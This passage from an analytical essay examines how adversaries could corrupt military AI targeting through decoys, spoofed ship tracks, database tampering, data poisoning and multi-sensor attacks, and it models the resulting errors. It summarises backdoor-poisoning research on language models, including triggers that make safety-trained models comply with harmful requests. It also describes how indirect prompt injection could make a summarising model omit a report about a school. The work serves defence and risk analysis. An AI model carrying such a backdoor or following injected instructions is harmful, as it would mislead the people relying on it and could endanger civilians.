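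NIST's terms do not cover all six points of entry. Vassilev and colleagues address attacks that exploit how models learn from data, and leave attacks resembling ordinary hacking to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. Changing "clinic" to "barracks" in a database therefore falls outside their subject, even though every AI tool that reads the database would repeat the mistake. Decoys fit the terms only loosely, because researchers usually take an adversarial image to be one that a person would still read correctly, whereas an inflatable tank is meant to fool people as well.

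### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

According to Breaking Defense, Serbian troops put pans of warm water in their decoys during NATO's 1999 air campaign so that infrared sensors would detect heat where cameras saw a vehicle. The two types of sensor were separate and shared no data, but both were wrong because the troops had designed the decoys to fool both. The harpoon on the fishing boat also caused two cameras to err together, though nobody had put it there to deceive them.

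The decoys' effect is disputed. NATO's assessment after the war counted 93 tanks as hit. In May 2000, Newsweek reported that a US Air Force team searching the ground had found only 14 destroyed. The Pentagon stood by the higher figure. The gap can't be used to count the bombs wasted on decoys, since some of the missing tanks could have been damaged and towed away, and pilots can also miss real tanks.

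Ukraine has used replicas of the American HIMARS rocket launcher as decoys. The Washington Post reported in August 2022, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukraine had an interest in this claim, and outsiders could not easily check it. If it is true, the replicas deceived whoever was choosing targets from Russian drone footage. That would be good evidence that cheap decoys work against a modern army, but little evidence about AI, because the report does not describe software identifying the targets.

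The car tyres that Russian crews laid over parked bombers from 2023 may be a better example of fooling software specifically. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. A person would still recognise the aircraft. Moore gave no error rates, and it is unclear whether the tyres ever saved a bomber.

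All these methods protected military equipment, but they could still endanger civilians indirectly. An army that has wasted missiles on dummies may start to distrust harmless appearances and treat a site's lack of military features as a sign of good camouflage. Nothing about a real clinic's appearance would then convince that army it was civilian.

### False broadcasts and fabricated pages

Ships and aircraft broadcast their identity and position so that others can avoid them. Because the systems were designed for safety among cooperating users, receivers generally accept the broadcasts without verifying them. In June 2021, ship-tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but USNI News reported that webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa at the time. It is not publicly known who falsified the tracks.

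The webcam could settle the matter because it showed the ships themselves. A second tracking website would not have helped if it used the same feed. Fusion software such as Palantir's MetaConstellation takes in ship-tracking signals, although an experienced user would presumably give a broadcast less weight than a radar track.

Open-source material is more plentiful and easier for an adversary to reach. Krohley (2025) argues in *Anchoring Intelligence* that AI agents can now run thousands of false accounts at once, each with its own posting history, and produce fake news articles and satellite images of deployments that never happened. Military systems that draw on the internet would then base recommendations on invented events. Krohley runs an advisory firm and writes from experience with governments and armed forces, but the article is an opinion piece that reports no measurements and does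 not show that a fabricated page has changed an American target record.

An enemy could also corrupt public maps, which some experts want software to check target records against automatically. An enemy who knew of these checks could list a command post as a clinic, in the hope that the software would reject a correct record. Enough of these entries would cause so many false alarms that reviewers might stop taking the tool seriously. Deleting a real school from a map could do more direct harm, but the school would probably have many other traces online, as the one in Minab did, and the enemy would have to remove those too.

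### Tampering with a stored record

The National Academies regard computer networks as the most likely route to an AI system, whether the intruder targets its data, software or output. An intruder who can edit the output does not need to manipulate the model. They also warn that ordinary weaknesses, such as insiders, stolen privileges and flaws in purchased software, may be a larger risk than the newer attacks on AI.

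An intruder who changed a site's function in a single MIDB entry could mislead several checks at once, because American target lists and no-strike lists both draw on that database. If the intruder used a valid account, the edit might look like an ordinary update. It might also look more trustworthy than the correct entry it replaced, because it would carry a recent date.

An outdated record and a falsified one can contain the same error, but detecting them takes different evidence. An analyst checking the edit log could find that someone changed a building's listed function at three in the morning from an unusual terminal. That check would not have caught the error at Minab, where the record was outdated. A fresh look at the building could catch both kinds of error, unless the enemy had also altered what was visible there.

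Belgrade and Minab are the best-documented cases of wrong target records, and neither involved a known intrusion. This is only weak evidence that intrusions are rare, because an agency that discovered one would have good reasons to keep it secret.

### How few documents can poison a model

When researchers measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, it seemed impractical for large language models, because larger models need more data and the same percentage means more poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The research team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

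The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured the attack's success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger.

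The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which for this model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could quickly write or generate 250 documents, but producing 155,000 would be a substantial operation.

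The pattern held for other behaviour. In one test, an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. In another, the researchers poisoned the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The models learned to comply with such requests when the trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The models still behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor hard to find by chance.

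The experiment removes one reason for thinking large models safe, that they dilute the poison, but it does not show that anyone could plant a useful backdoor in a finished commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor learned before safety training survives it, and they describe previous findings on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than describing a certain kind of building as military, and more complex behaviours might require more poisoned documents.

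The figure of 250 does not carry over to image classifiers either. A classifier for satellite pictures learns from a smaller set of labelled images, and a military may control most of it. Outsiders would have fewer chances to add false images, but each one would make up a larger share of the set. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets.

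Conti mainly argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' training data. He considers a compromised engineer on the other side the most effective route, but also the hardest and riskiest. He cites no documented case of military data poisoning. He acknowledges that a corrupted system might harm civilians and that the adversary could then blame the United States. That risk deserves more weight than he gives it, because whoever corrupts a targeting system has little control over where the resulting errors fall. Conti wants triggers that work only in defined military situations, but he concedes that poisoning can only raise the probability of misidentification.

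If developers keep retraining a model on battlefield images, an enemy may be able to corrupt it without an insider. The National Academies point out that such data include whatever the adversary has chosen to show. If an army parks dummy launchers in the same valley for months and analysts label them as real, the next version of the classifier will learn to recognise dummies as launchers. According to Breaking Defense, the National Security Agency let its analysts mark a model's outputs as right or wrong to improve the model. This feedback helps when the analysts know the truth, but if the decoy has fooled them too, their corrections will strengthen the error.

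### Looking for backdoors

Testing for a backdoor is difficult because there are too many possible triggers to try, a problem the National Academies call intractable. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to work on detection. Its researchers took two main approaches. They examined the numbers inside a model for traces of tampering, and they tried to work backwards from the model to the trigger.

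The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a shift from detecting backdoors towards mitigating them, which means making a model safer whether or not anyone has found its trigger. The shift may suggest that detection alone was not reliable enough, though the programme may also have widened its aims because its first stage went well. The report lists the test datasets the programme produced among the main contributions.

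TrojAI's testers also examined backdoors that work only part of the time, and the report treats their detectability separately. A backdoor that mislabels one building in five could still serve an enemy's purpose. The testers also looked at "natural trojans", patterns in a model that act like triggers although nobody planted them. Finding one reveals a real weakness but does not prove sabotage.

### Instructions hidden in a document

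A language model receives its user's request and any accompanying documents as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates material to summarise from instructions to follow. Someone who can add a document to that stream may therefore be able to influence the model's behaviour. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never communicates with the model directly. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a way to cause wrong outputs, disrupt a service or extract private information.

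Injected instructions could matter for Maven, in which Anthropic's Claude reportedly scanned and summarised documents. Intelligence staff read captured files, intercepted messages and foreign websites, many of them written by the people they are trying to understand. A lie in such a document gives the model a false statement, which it may report along with its source. An injected instruction can instead affect how the model handles the other documents. For example, a summary of 40 reports might leave out the one that describes a building as a school.

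Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, because a reviewer who reads only the summary sees nothing unusual. Reviewers could find the omission by reading the original reports, but the summary is meant to save them that work. Public accounts of Maven do not cover how Claude's inputs were screened, and no public report describes a successful injection against it. It is therefore unknown whether such an attack would get through.

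### Fooling several sensors at once

Deceiving two sensors should be harder than deceiving one. If the sensors work on different principles, one can expose a trick aimed at the other. For example, a painted silhouette of an aircraft may fool a camera but gives no radar return. Most experiments on this have used self-driving cars, which combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

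*Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes physical objects designed to go undetected by both sensors. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several types of object and several programs that combine camera and lidar data. In a simulation of one complete driving system, the car hit the object every time. The researchers also confirmed the effect using printed objects and real sensors, but the collisions happened only in the simulation.

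An adversary may not need to attack both sensors. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2024) altered what the camera saw and left the lidar data untouched. A standard score for detecting objects, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 to 0.35. If a program relies heavily on one sensor, fooling that sensor can be enough. The leave-one-out test for fusion software could measure that reliance in advance.

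Vassilev and colleagues call it an open question whether fusion makes models more resistant to attack. They cite several papers in which models combining types of data resisted attacks better, and others in which simultaneous attacks on all the types succeeded. Overhead surveillance also differs from driving, since an object by the road has to fool a car for only a few seconds at close range, whereas a decoy may have to fool satellites and drones for weeks, in changing light and from many angles.

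### Easier to fool, or harder to fool in the field?

A common view is that learned systems are easier to deceive than people. The National Academies note that a little extra noise in a sensor's data, invisible to a person, can confuse a model. Models also do not reliably detect inputs unlike anything in their training data. Breaking Defense gives the example of a stop sign, which a driver reads in context, while software examines a few narrow features and can mistake it for another sign because of some tape.

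This view is well supported for altered images, but it does not mean that people are hard to fool in general. The decoys in Kosovo were made to fool human eyes as well as sensors, and analysts may miss slow changes that a program comparing images would find. A reviewer who looks at the original picture is a strong check against deceptions that affect only software, but may be no better than the classifier at recognizing a well-made dummy, which can fool both.

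The opposing view is that clever attacks on AI are unreliable outside the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that in most demonstrations, researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. An enemy has to make a pattern that still works through dust, at an unknown distance, against a sensor whose details are secret. The National Academies found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against the protected systems the Air Force uses.

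DARPA's earlier programme GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) produced public tools for testing models, including a collection of more than 1,000 photographs. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, printed patterns designed to fool object detectors, placed them in public places, and photographed them from various distances and angles. The patterns were hard to keep effective under these conditions, but some still worked, occasionally even on a model they had not been designed for.

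The National Academies also qualify their finding. They say that an attack developed on a more accessible model might work on the real one without access to it, and that an adversary can use camouflage without breaking into anything. Their confidence also rested on the security of Air Force networks in 2023, so it would not hold if an intruder got in.

Some evidence from fraud suggests that attackers outside the laboratory may not need fragile techniques. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial program that detects fake login pages. Among 4,600 pages that the program was unsure about, researchers found 100 that had been altered to evade it. The criminals had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring, not the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. In the second half of 2020, a face-recognition service used by American unemployment offices recorded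 more than 80,000 attempts to fool it, some using only a mask. These attackers could easily try again after each failure, but an army hiding a launcher often cannot.

DARPA is now trying to replace such analogies with tests. On its page for *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), it says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems remain "largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military AI in realistic exercises. SIGNAL Media reports that the programme plans to start with unmanned ground vehicles and then repeat the exercises with drones, taking about two years in total.

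The red team has to account for cameras and lidar on the ground vehicles and for ordinary and thermal cameras on the drones, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Teams will also receive different amounts of information about the systems they attack, so the exercises could show how much an enemy's success depends on inside knowledge, which would bear directly on the argument about fragility.

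The programme still seems to be at an early stage. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract to develop methods for the programme, and no results appear to be public. Even good results would leave much of the targeting chain untested, because SABER's exercises involve autonomous vehicles and drones, while the record of a fixed building passes through databases, documents and human reviewers. The National Academies found in 2023 that the effect of adversarial attacks on people and AI working together was not well understood, and an exercise on a self-driving truck will add little to that understanding.

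## How an adversary changes the error model

Engineers estimate miss rates, and the beta factor for shared misses, from errors that arise by accident. Both figures depend on which inputs the checks receive, so an adversary who controls some of the inputs can make them wrong without touching the software. The argument has three premises:

1. Engineers measure reliability on inputs that nobody chose in order to defeat the system.
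2. An adversary chooses inputs on which the system fails.
3. The adversary can find such inputs and get them in front of the system.

If all three are true, the measured figures do not limit how often the system fails under attack.

Ordinary accuracy tests use conditions that arise independently of the classifier's weaknesses. Testers may include photographs taken in fog, but fog does not form over a site because the classifier does badly in it. Tests with simulated attackers do include conditions chosen to exploit weaknesses, but their results cover only the attacks the testers tried. The National Academies found in 2023 that research on attacks focused on benchmark datasets, which are inadequate for simulating operational attacks, and that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against new ones.

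Pai defines a detector's failure rate as the sum of the probabilities of all the images it gets wrong, so the rate depends on how often those images appear. A detector that fails on one image in 10,000 has a failure rate of 0.0001 if each image is equally likely. If an adversary can present that one image every time, the same detector has a failure rate of 1. An adversary can also raise the rate by waiting for the right conditions. The classifier in the earlier haze example has an average miss rate of 10%, but this rises to 55% if the adversary acts only on hazy days.

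The third premise is the doubtful one, because an enemy may be unable to find an input that causes an error or to make it work in the field. But the conclusion is only that the error rate under attack can exceed the ordinary rate, not that errors under attack are common. The ordinary rate is closer to a minimum, since an adversary who wants errors can always do nothing and leave the accidental ones in place.

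### A formula for the mixed case

An adversary will usually reach only some of the inputs. The expected share of wrong records that get past every check is then a mix of the ordinary average and the worst case:

L = (1 − α) · E[ℓ(x)] + α · max E[ℓ(a(x))], with the maximum taken over all a in A

- L is the loss, here the expected share of wrong records that pass.
- x is a wrong record, together with the evidence about its site.
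- ℓ(x) is 1 if all the checks miss the error and 0 if at least one catches it.
- E is the average over wrong records.
- α is the share of wrong records that the adversary reaches.
- A is the set of alterations that the threat model allows, and a is one of them.
- a(x) is the same record and evidence after the alteration.

In the illustrative example of 1,000 nominated targets, 50 records are wrong. With a beta factor of 0.1 and no attack, the probability that all three checks miss the same error is 0.0107, so the expected number of wrong approvals is 0.54.

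Now suppose an adversary shields 5 of the 50 records, which means arranging for all three checks to miss the error together with probability 0.8. The adversary did not have to cause the original errors. With α at 0.1,

L = 0.9 × 0.0107 + 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.090

The 50 wrong records now lead to about 4.5 wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations, more than eight times as many as before. The 5 shielded records account for 4.0 of those approvals.

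Each check's average accuracy hardly changes. If each check misses 80% of the shielded records, the results are:

| Wrong records shielded | Wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations | Fall in each check's accuracy over the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | none |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.07 percentage points |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.35 percentage points |
| 10 | 8.4 | 0.7 percentage points |

A tester who looked only at wrong records would have a slightly better chance of noticing the attack. Each check's miss rate rises from 10% to 17%, so each check would miss eight or nine of the 50 wrong records instead of five. But even without an attack, a check would miss eight or more about 12% of the time. A test on planted errors that the adversary had not shielded would show no change. Counting the errors that all three checks missed would be much more revealing, because this list would have four or five, compared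 with about one in every two lists without an attack. To count them, though, staff would have to establish the truth about each site from another source.

Improvements that reduce accidental errors do little against this attack. Halving the beta factor reduces wrong approvals from 0.54 to 0.29 when nobody is attacking, but only from 4.5 to 4.3 under this attack. Halving the adversary's success rate, from 0.8 to 0.4, would reduce them from 4.5 to 2.5.

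### Attacks that work on several models

An adversary who had to fool the three checks separately would need each deception to work about 93% of the time to fool all three 80% of the time. A single deception that affects all three needs to work only 80% of the time. Adversaries therefore have good reason to look for whatever the checks have in common.

An image that fools an attacker's substitute model may also fool the real one, because AI models can learn similar things. Suppose two classifiers each miss one accidental error in ten, independently, so that both miss one in 100. If an attacker's images fool the first classifier 90% of the time, and 60% of those that succeed also fool the second, both classifiers fail on 54% of the attacker's images.

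Images made to fool one model can also fool others, so an attacker can deliberately make several classifiers fail together. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, some inputs are hard for every program. Accidents produce such inputs only occasionally, but an attacker searches for them. An attacker can also train several substitute models and keep only the images that fool all of them, which selects for weaknesses the models share. Buying a second classifier from another company protects against this only if the two classifiers have learned different things.

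The 60% figure is invented, and there is little field evidence that an attack designed for one model will fool another. MITRE's printed patterns, for example, only occasionally fooled a second model. Altering an image also has no effect on a source based on intercepted calls. To get a false record past all three checks, an adversary would probably need something that affects them all, such as a convincing decoy or a false entry in a shared database.

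Staff who fitted a beta factor to the attacked list would get about 0.5 instead of 0.1. That estimate would apply only to that attack, and the next attack could produce a different value.

### Error rates that move

An adversary can learn from each attempt at deception, so past error rates predict future ones less reliably than they do for equipment such as a pump. Suppose an army has ten decoy designs. Nine of them fool the defender's checks 5% of the time, and one fools them 55% of the time. While the army uses all ten equally, decoys succeed 10% of the time. Once it notices which design draws fire and uses only that one, they succeed 55% of the time. A defender still relying on the 10% rate, however carefully measured, would badly underestimate how often decoys succeed.

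Brown and Cox point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that success rates also depend on the attacker's patience. An attacker who waits until an attack is very likely to work will attack less often, but a larger share of those attacks will succeed, even if the defences stay the same.

Their invented figures also show how past results can suggest the wrong defence:

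| | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B works about twice as well as type A for both groups of attackers, but the totals don't show this because elite attackers have almost always used type A. A defender who sees only the totals would therefore strengthen the defences against type A. If the new defences push elite attackers towards type B, their success rate nearly doubles. Intelligence staff could make the same mistake with a log of past deceptions if the enemy's best units had so far relied on one method.

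An adversary can also change how often human reviewers miss errors. Fan and colleagues simulated an attacker who times errors to fit a reviewer's trust in the software. If the software is accurate at first, the reviewer comes to trust it and may miss a later error. More frequent attacks were not always more effective, because visible errors make people stop relying on the software, and the attacker then loses influence. This limit on the attacker would probably be weak in targeting, where a reviewer may not learn that an approval was wrong until after the strike, if at all.

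There is little research on this interaction. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They filtered the papers partly by software, so they may have missed some, but only a very large undercount would change the conclusion.

### Errors with a direction

Accidental errors partly cancel out when reports are averaged. If 100 independent reports of a ship's position are each typically off by 10 metres, their average is typically off by 1 metre. If an enemy shifts all 100 reports 300 metres north, the average is about 300 metres off, but the software may still report an error of 1 metre.

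The direction of the errors in target records depends on whether the adversary wants to hide launchers, waste the other side's missiles on decoys, or provoke a strike on civilians. Only an adversary with the last aim is directly trying to cause the wrong approvals counted in the running example. Accuracy figures that treat all errors alike would not show these differences, so staff need separate figures for real targets rejected, decoys approved, and civilian objects approved.

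Hiding launchers can still increase wrong approvals indirectly. Suppose camouflage lowers a classifier's scores for real launchers, and the classifier's operator responds by accepting lower scores. In the earlier example of 10 launchers and 90 trucks, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 raised the number of trucks labelled "launcher" from 1 to 12. Some of those trucks could be civilian, although the enemy was only trying to protect its launchers.

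### Can anyone estimate the probability of an attack?

α is the hardest number in the formula to estimate because it depends on someone else's decision. Risk analysts have argued about such numbers since the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began using probabilistic risk analysis, the family of methods that includes fault trees, to assess terrorism.

A common formula for the risk of an attack was Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula cannot show how best to divide a defence budget and ignores correlations between the three factors. For example, if an intruder has a 90% chance of breaking into one database and a 10% chance of breaking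 into another, the average is 50%, but an intruder who knows which is weaker will choose it and succeed 90% of the time.

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2008) made a similar criticism of a DHS model of biological attacks. The model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage each attack would do.

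In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the use of probabilities. They accepted that terrorists are intelligent and may adapt, and suggested that game theory could help. But they argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered systems.

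As a statement about probability, this is defensible. A commander can be 10% confident that an enemy has tampered with a target list, just as a forecaster can be 10% confident of rain. The difficulty comes in using the number to choose a defence, and Brown and Cox show why with two possible attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance. Without extra defences, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can either reduce the deaths from B to 100,000 or reduce the deaths from both to 200,000 each. The expected deaths, worked out from their figures, depend on what the attacker can find out first:

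| | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend against B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Defend against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who learns nothing more will choose B, so the defender does better to concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out that B would fail, A becomes the attacker's better choice, and splitting the defences saves more lives. The probability of attack A is 0%, 40% or 30%, depending on the attacker's research, although the defender has the same information each time. Brown and Cox therefore recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here means defending against both attacks.

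An adversary who knows an estimate can also make it wrong. In another of their examples, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who knows the ranking always chooses the middle one. The attack ranked most likely therefore never happens, whatever order the experts choose.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that small examples do not prove that the alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim. Both answers are right, but Ezell's point about scale still partly holds, because showing that one method fails in a two-attack example does not show that another works with thousands of target records.

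They also disagreed about forecasting. Ezell cited a DARPA system for predicting political crises, whose benchmarks were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation that found a naive model could come close to those benchmarks largely by assuming that nothing would change. Such a model misses every new conflict. A forecast that this month's target records will contain as many deceptions as last month's could likewise score well for years and fail when an enemy changed methods.

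The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a reasonable way to organise information. But it judged DHS's methods inadequate for supporting decisions, except on natural disasters, because nobody had tested their validity. It also recommended considering alternatives to fixed probabilities for intelligent adversaries. A Newswise press release, *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, reports a similar approach, in which probabilities remain useful for an adversary's capabilities, a target's vulnerabilities and an attack's consequences.

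That division suits targeting well. Testers can measure how often a particular decoy gets past the three checks (0.8 in the running example), but they can't determine how many records an enemy will try to shield, because the enemy can change its plans after the test.

### Models in which the attacker chooses

Analysts can model an attack as the adversary's decision instead of guessing its probability. The National Academies' 2008 committee suggested keeping the DHS model's tree of events but letting the simulated terrorist choose whichever branch has the highest expected damage. Chance events, such as equipment failures, would keep their probabilities.

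The committee also described a three-move game in which the defender invests in defences that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage. In targeting, a commander might choose which checks to fund, an enemy might then choose which records to shield, and staff might use their remaining time to re-examine part of the list. The committee called this model very conservative but considered protection against the worst attacks good management. The model assumes that the attacker is trying to maximise the damage that the defender is trying to minimise. If an enemy only wants to hide its launchers, there should be fewer wrong approvals than the model predicts.

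Adversarial risk analysis is less pessimistic. The analyst models the adversary's decision but assigns probabilities to what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Suppose staff think there is a 50% chance that the adversary can shield no records, a 30% chance that it can shield one, and a 20% chance that it can shield five. The expected number of wrong approvals is then about 1.6 per 1,000, compared with 4.5 in the worst of these cases.

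This uses more of what staff know, but Brown and Cox's objection also applies, because the staff may not know what the enemy has learned. The enemy's choice may also depend on what it thinks the staff believe, which the staff would have to guess. The result is useful if changing the 20% to 10% or 40% doesn't change the decision, and much less useful if it does.

Attack trees look like fault trees, but the top event is an attacker's goal and the lowest events are steps the attacker can take. Each step can have a cost instead of a probability. Here is an example with invented costs:

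```
A clinic passes the checks as a barracks (OR: the cheapest branch counts)
├── Falsify the database entry (AND: add the costs)
│   ├── Obtain a valid account              40
│   └── Change the entry and its date        5
└── Stage a false scene (AND: add the costs)
    ├── Place dummy vehicles at the site    12
    └── Keep them in place for weeks         6
```

The cheapest attack, staging a scene, costs 18. If better sensors made that too expensive, the attacker could still falsify the entry for 45. In a fault tree, removing one of two causes removes all the errors it produced. Here the attacker can switch to the other branch, so the benefit of a defence depends on the cost of the next-cheapest attack.

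An attack-fault tree includes accidents as well as attacks, so it fits the running example, in which 50 records are wrong by accident and the adversary only has to keep the checks from detecting 5 of them. Exploiting an existing error may cost much less than creating one. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) warns against merging safety and security measures into a single number. Its method looks for the attacks that no other attack beats on every measure. If one attack costs 10 and works 30% of the time, and another costs 45 and works 80% of the time, both belong in the set. An attack that costs 50 and works 60% of the time is excluded because the second attack costs less and works more often.

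*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) surveys earlier attempts to combine safety and security analysis and identifies gaps in them. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) adds the defender's measures to attack-fault trees, and *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents a set of software tools. Like fault trees, the models in all of this work include only the events that somebody thought of.

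### Would worst-case analysis forbid every system?

One objection is that an adversary with unlimited power could get all 50 wrong records past any set of checks, and could also deceive a staff working with paper maps. If the possibility of disaster were enough to reject a system, armed forces could not use any method of choosing targets.

The formula does limit the adversary's power. The set A contains only what a particular adversary can plausibly do, and α limits how many records that adversary reaches. The result also has to be compared with the worst case of each alternative. Delay usually does less harm when the target is a fixed building than when it is a launcher, so the same analysis could justify stricter rules for old buildings.

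The National Academies report that making a system more robust to attack often worsens its ordinary performance, and that this trade-off is not well understood. Suppose the ordinary versions of the three checks allow 0.54 wrong approvals per 1,000 without an attack and 4.5 with one, while hardened versions allow 0.9 and 2.5. An analyst would choose the ordinary checks if considering only the average without an attack, but the hardened ones if considering only the worst case. Weighting the two cases by probability favours the hardened checks if the chance of an attack is above about 15%.

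Staff therefore only need to judge whether the probability is above or below 15%, not estimate it exactly. This only partly answers the criticism of using probabilities for intelligent opponents, because an enemy that finds out which checks are in use may attack the ordinary ones more often. Staff should compare the 15% with the chance of an attack on the checks they actually choose.

A better objection is that the analyst decides what goes into A and can therefore influence the answer. If only a staged scene could shield the 5 records, a threat model without staged scenes would give 0.54 wrong approvals, and one with them would give 4.5. A commander who sees only the final number cannot tell which threat model produced it, so analysts should report the list of attacks along with the number.

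## Checks that still work when some inputs are hostile

In the illustrative example of 1,000 nominated targets, an adversary who shields 5 of the 50 wrong records raises the expected number of wrong approvals from 0.54 to about 4.5. A control can lower that number by reducing how many records are wrong, limiting how many of them the adversary can reach, removing some of the adversary's methods, or making the checks less likely to miss the same error. Some popular controls do none of these directly and only show staff where their defences are weak.

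### Expiry dates

An expiry rule stops staff from nominating a record if the site was last observed longer ago than a set limit. In the running example, reviews every three years leave 30 of the 1,000 records outdated. A one-year limit would reduce that to about 10, leaving 30 wrong records in total, including those wrong for other reasons. Without an attack, wrong approvals would fall from 0.54 to 0.32. If the adversary still shielded 5 records, wrong approvals would fall only from 4.5 to 4.3, so expiry mainly protects against accidents.

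What happened at Minab was an accident, and the record had been wrong for about nine years. An expiry rule might have caught the error, depending on the rule's details. If the limit ran from the last edit, correcting a spelling would renew the record. Reviewers also looked at the school several times without changing its label, so renewal should require someone to state what the building is used for now and on what evidence. The software also has to block the nomination of a target whose record has expired, because commanders reportedly set aside warnings before the war. Commanders will probably want a way to override the block in emergencies. Requiring a named officer to sign a reason for each override would at least make exceptions easy to count.

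Expiry does little against an intruder, because anyone who can change "clinic" to "barracks" in a database can probably enter yesterday's date as well.

### Signed provenance

A digital signature makes later edits to an intelligence record detectable. The signing agency's software combines the record with a secret key to produce a code, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. Changing a single word or date makes the check fail. If the satellite operator signs the image, the analyst signs the label and the headquarters signs the coordinates, the record includes a signed history of who supplied each part.

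A valid signature proves where an input came from but doesn't prove that it is accurate. An analyst can sign an honest mistake, a satellite operator can sign a genuine picture of a dummy launcher, and an insider with a valid key can sign a lie. The coordinates for the Belgrade bombing and the target record for Minab both came from the expected agencies, so both could have carried valid signatures despite being wrong.

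In the earlier attack tree, with its invented costs, falsifying a database entry cost the adversary 45 and staging a false scene cost 18. If signatures raised the cost of falsifying an entry to 200, the cheapest attack would still be staging a scene, at 18. Signatures would matter more once better sensors had made staged scenes expensive.

Signed provenance also helps with accidental errors. When staff learn that a source was wrong, they can find every record based on it. Fusion software can detect that two reports come from one photograph and count them once.

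The Pentagon already has a similar requirement for programmers. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test code, and must treat AI-written code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An equivalent rule for target records, which the instruction does not cover, would have staff treat an AI-generated label as unverified until someone had compared it with the original evidence.

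### A fresh look from a source the enemy cannot reach

A fourth check that shares no input with the other three has a much larger effect. If it independently misses one wrong record in ten, it cuts wrong approvals in the illustrative example from 4.5 to about 0.45. It works equally well on accidental errors and on the 5 shielded records, because the adversary prepared those records to pass only the other three checks.

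This holds only while the adversary cannot manipulate what the new source observes. Dummy vehicles that have stood outside a clinic for weeks may look as real in a new drone's images as they did in the old satellite's. If the deception works on the fourth check whenever it works on the other three, the fourth check catches only accidental errors, and wrong approvals fall only to about 4.05.

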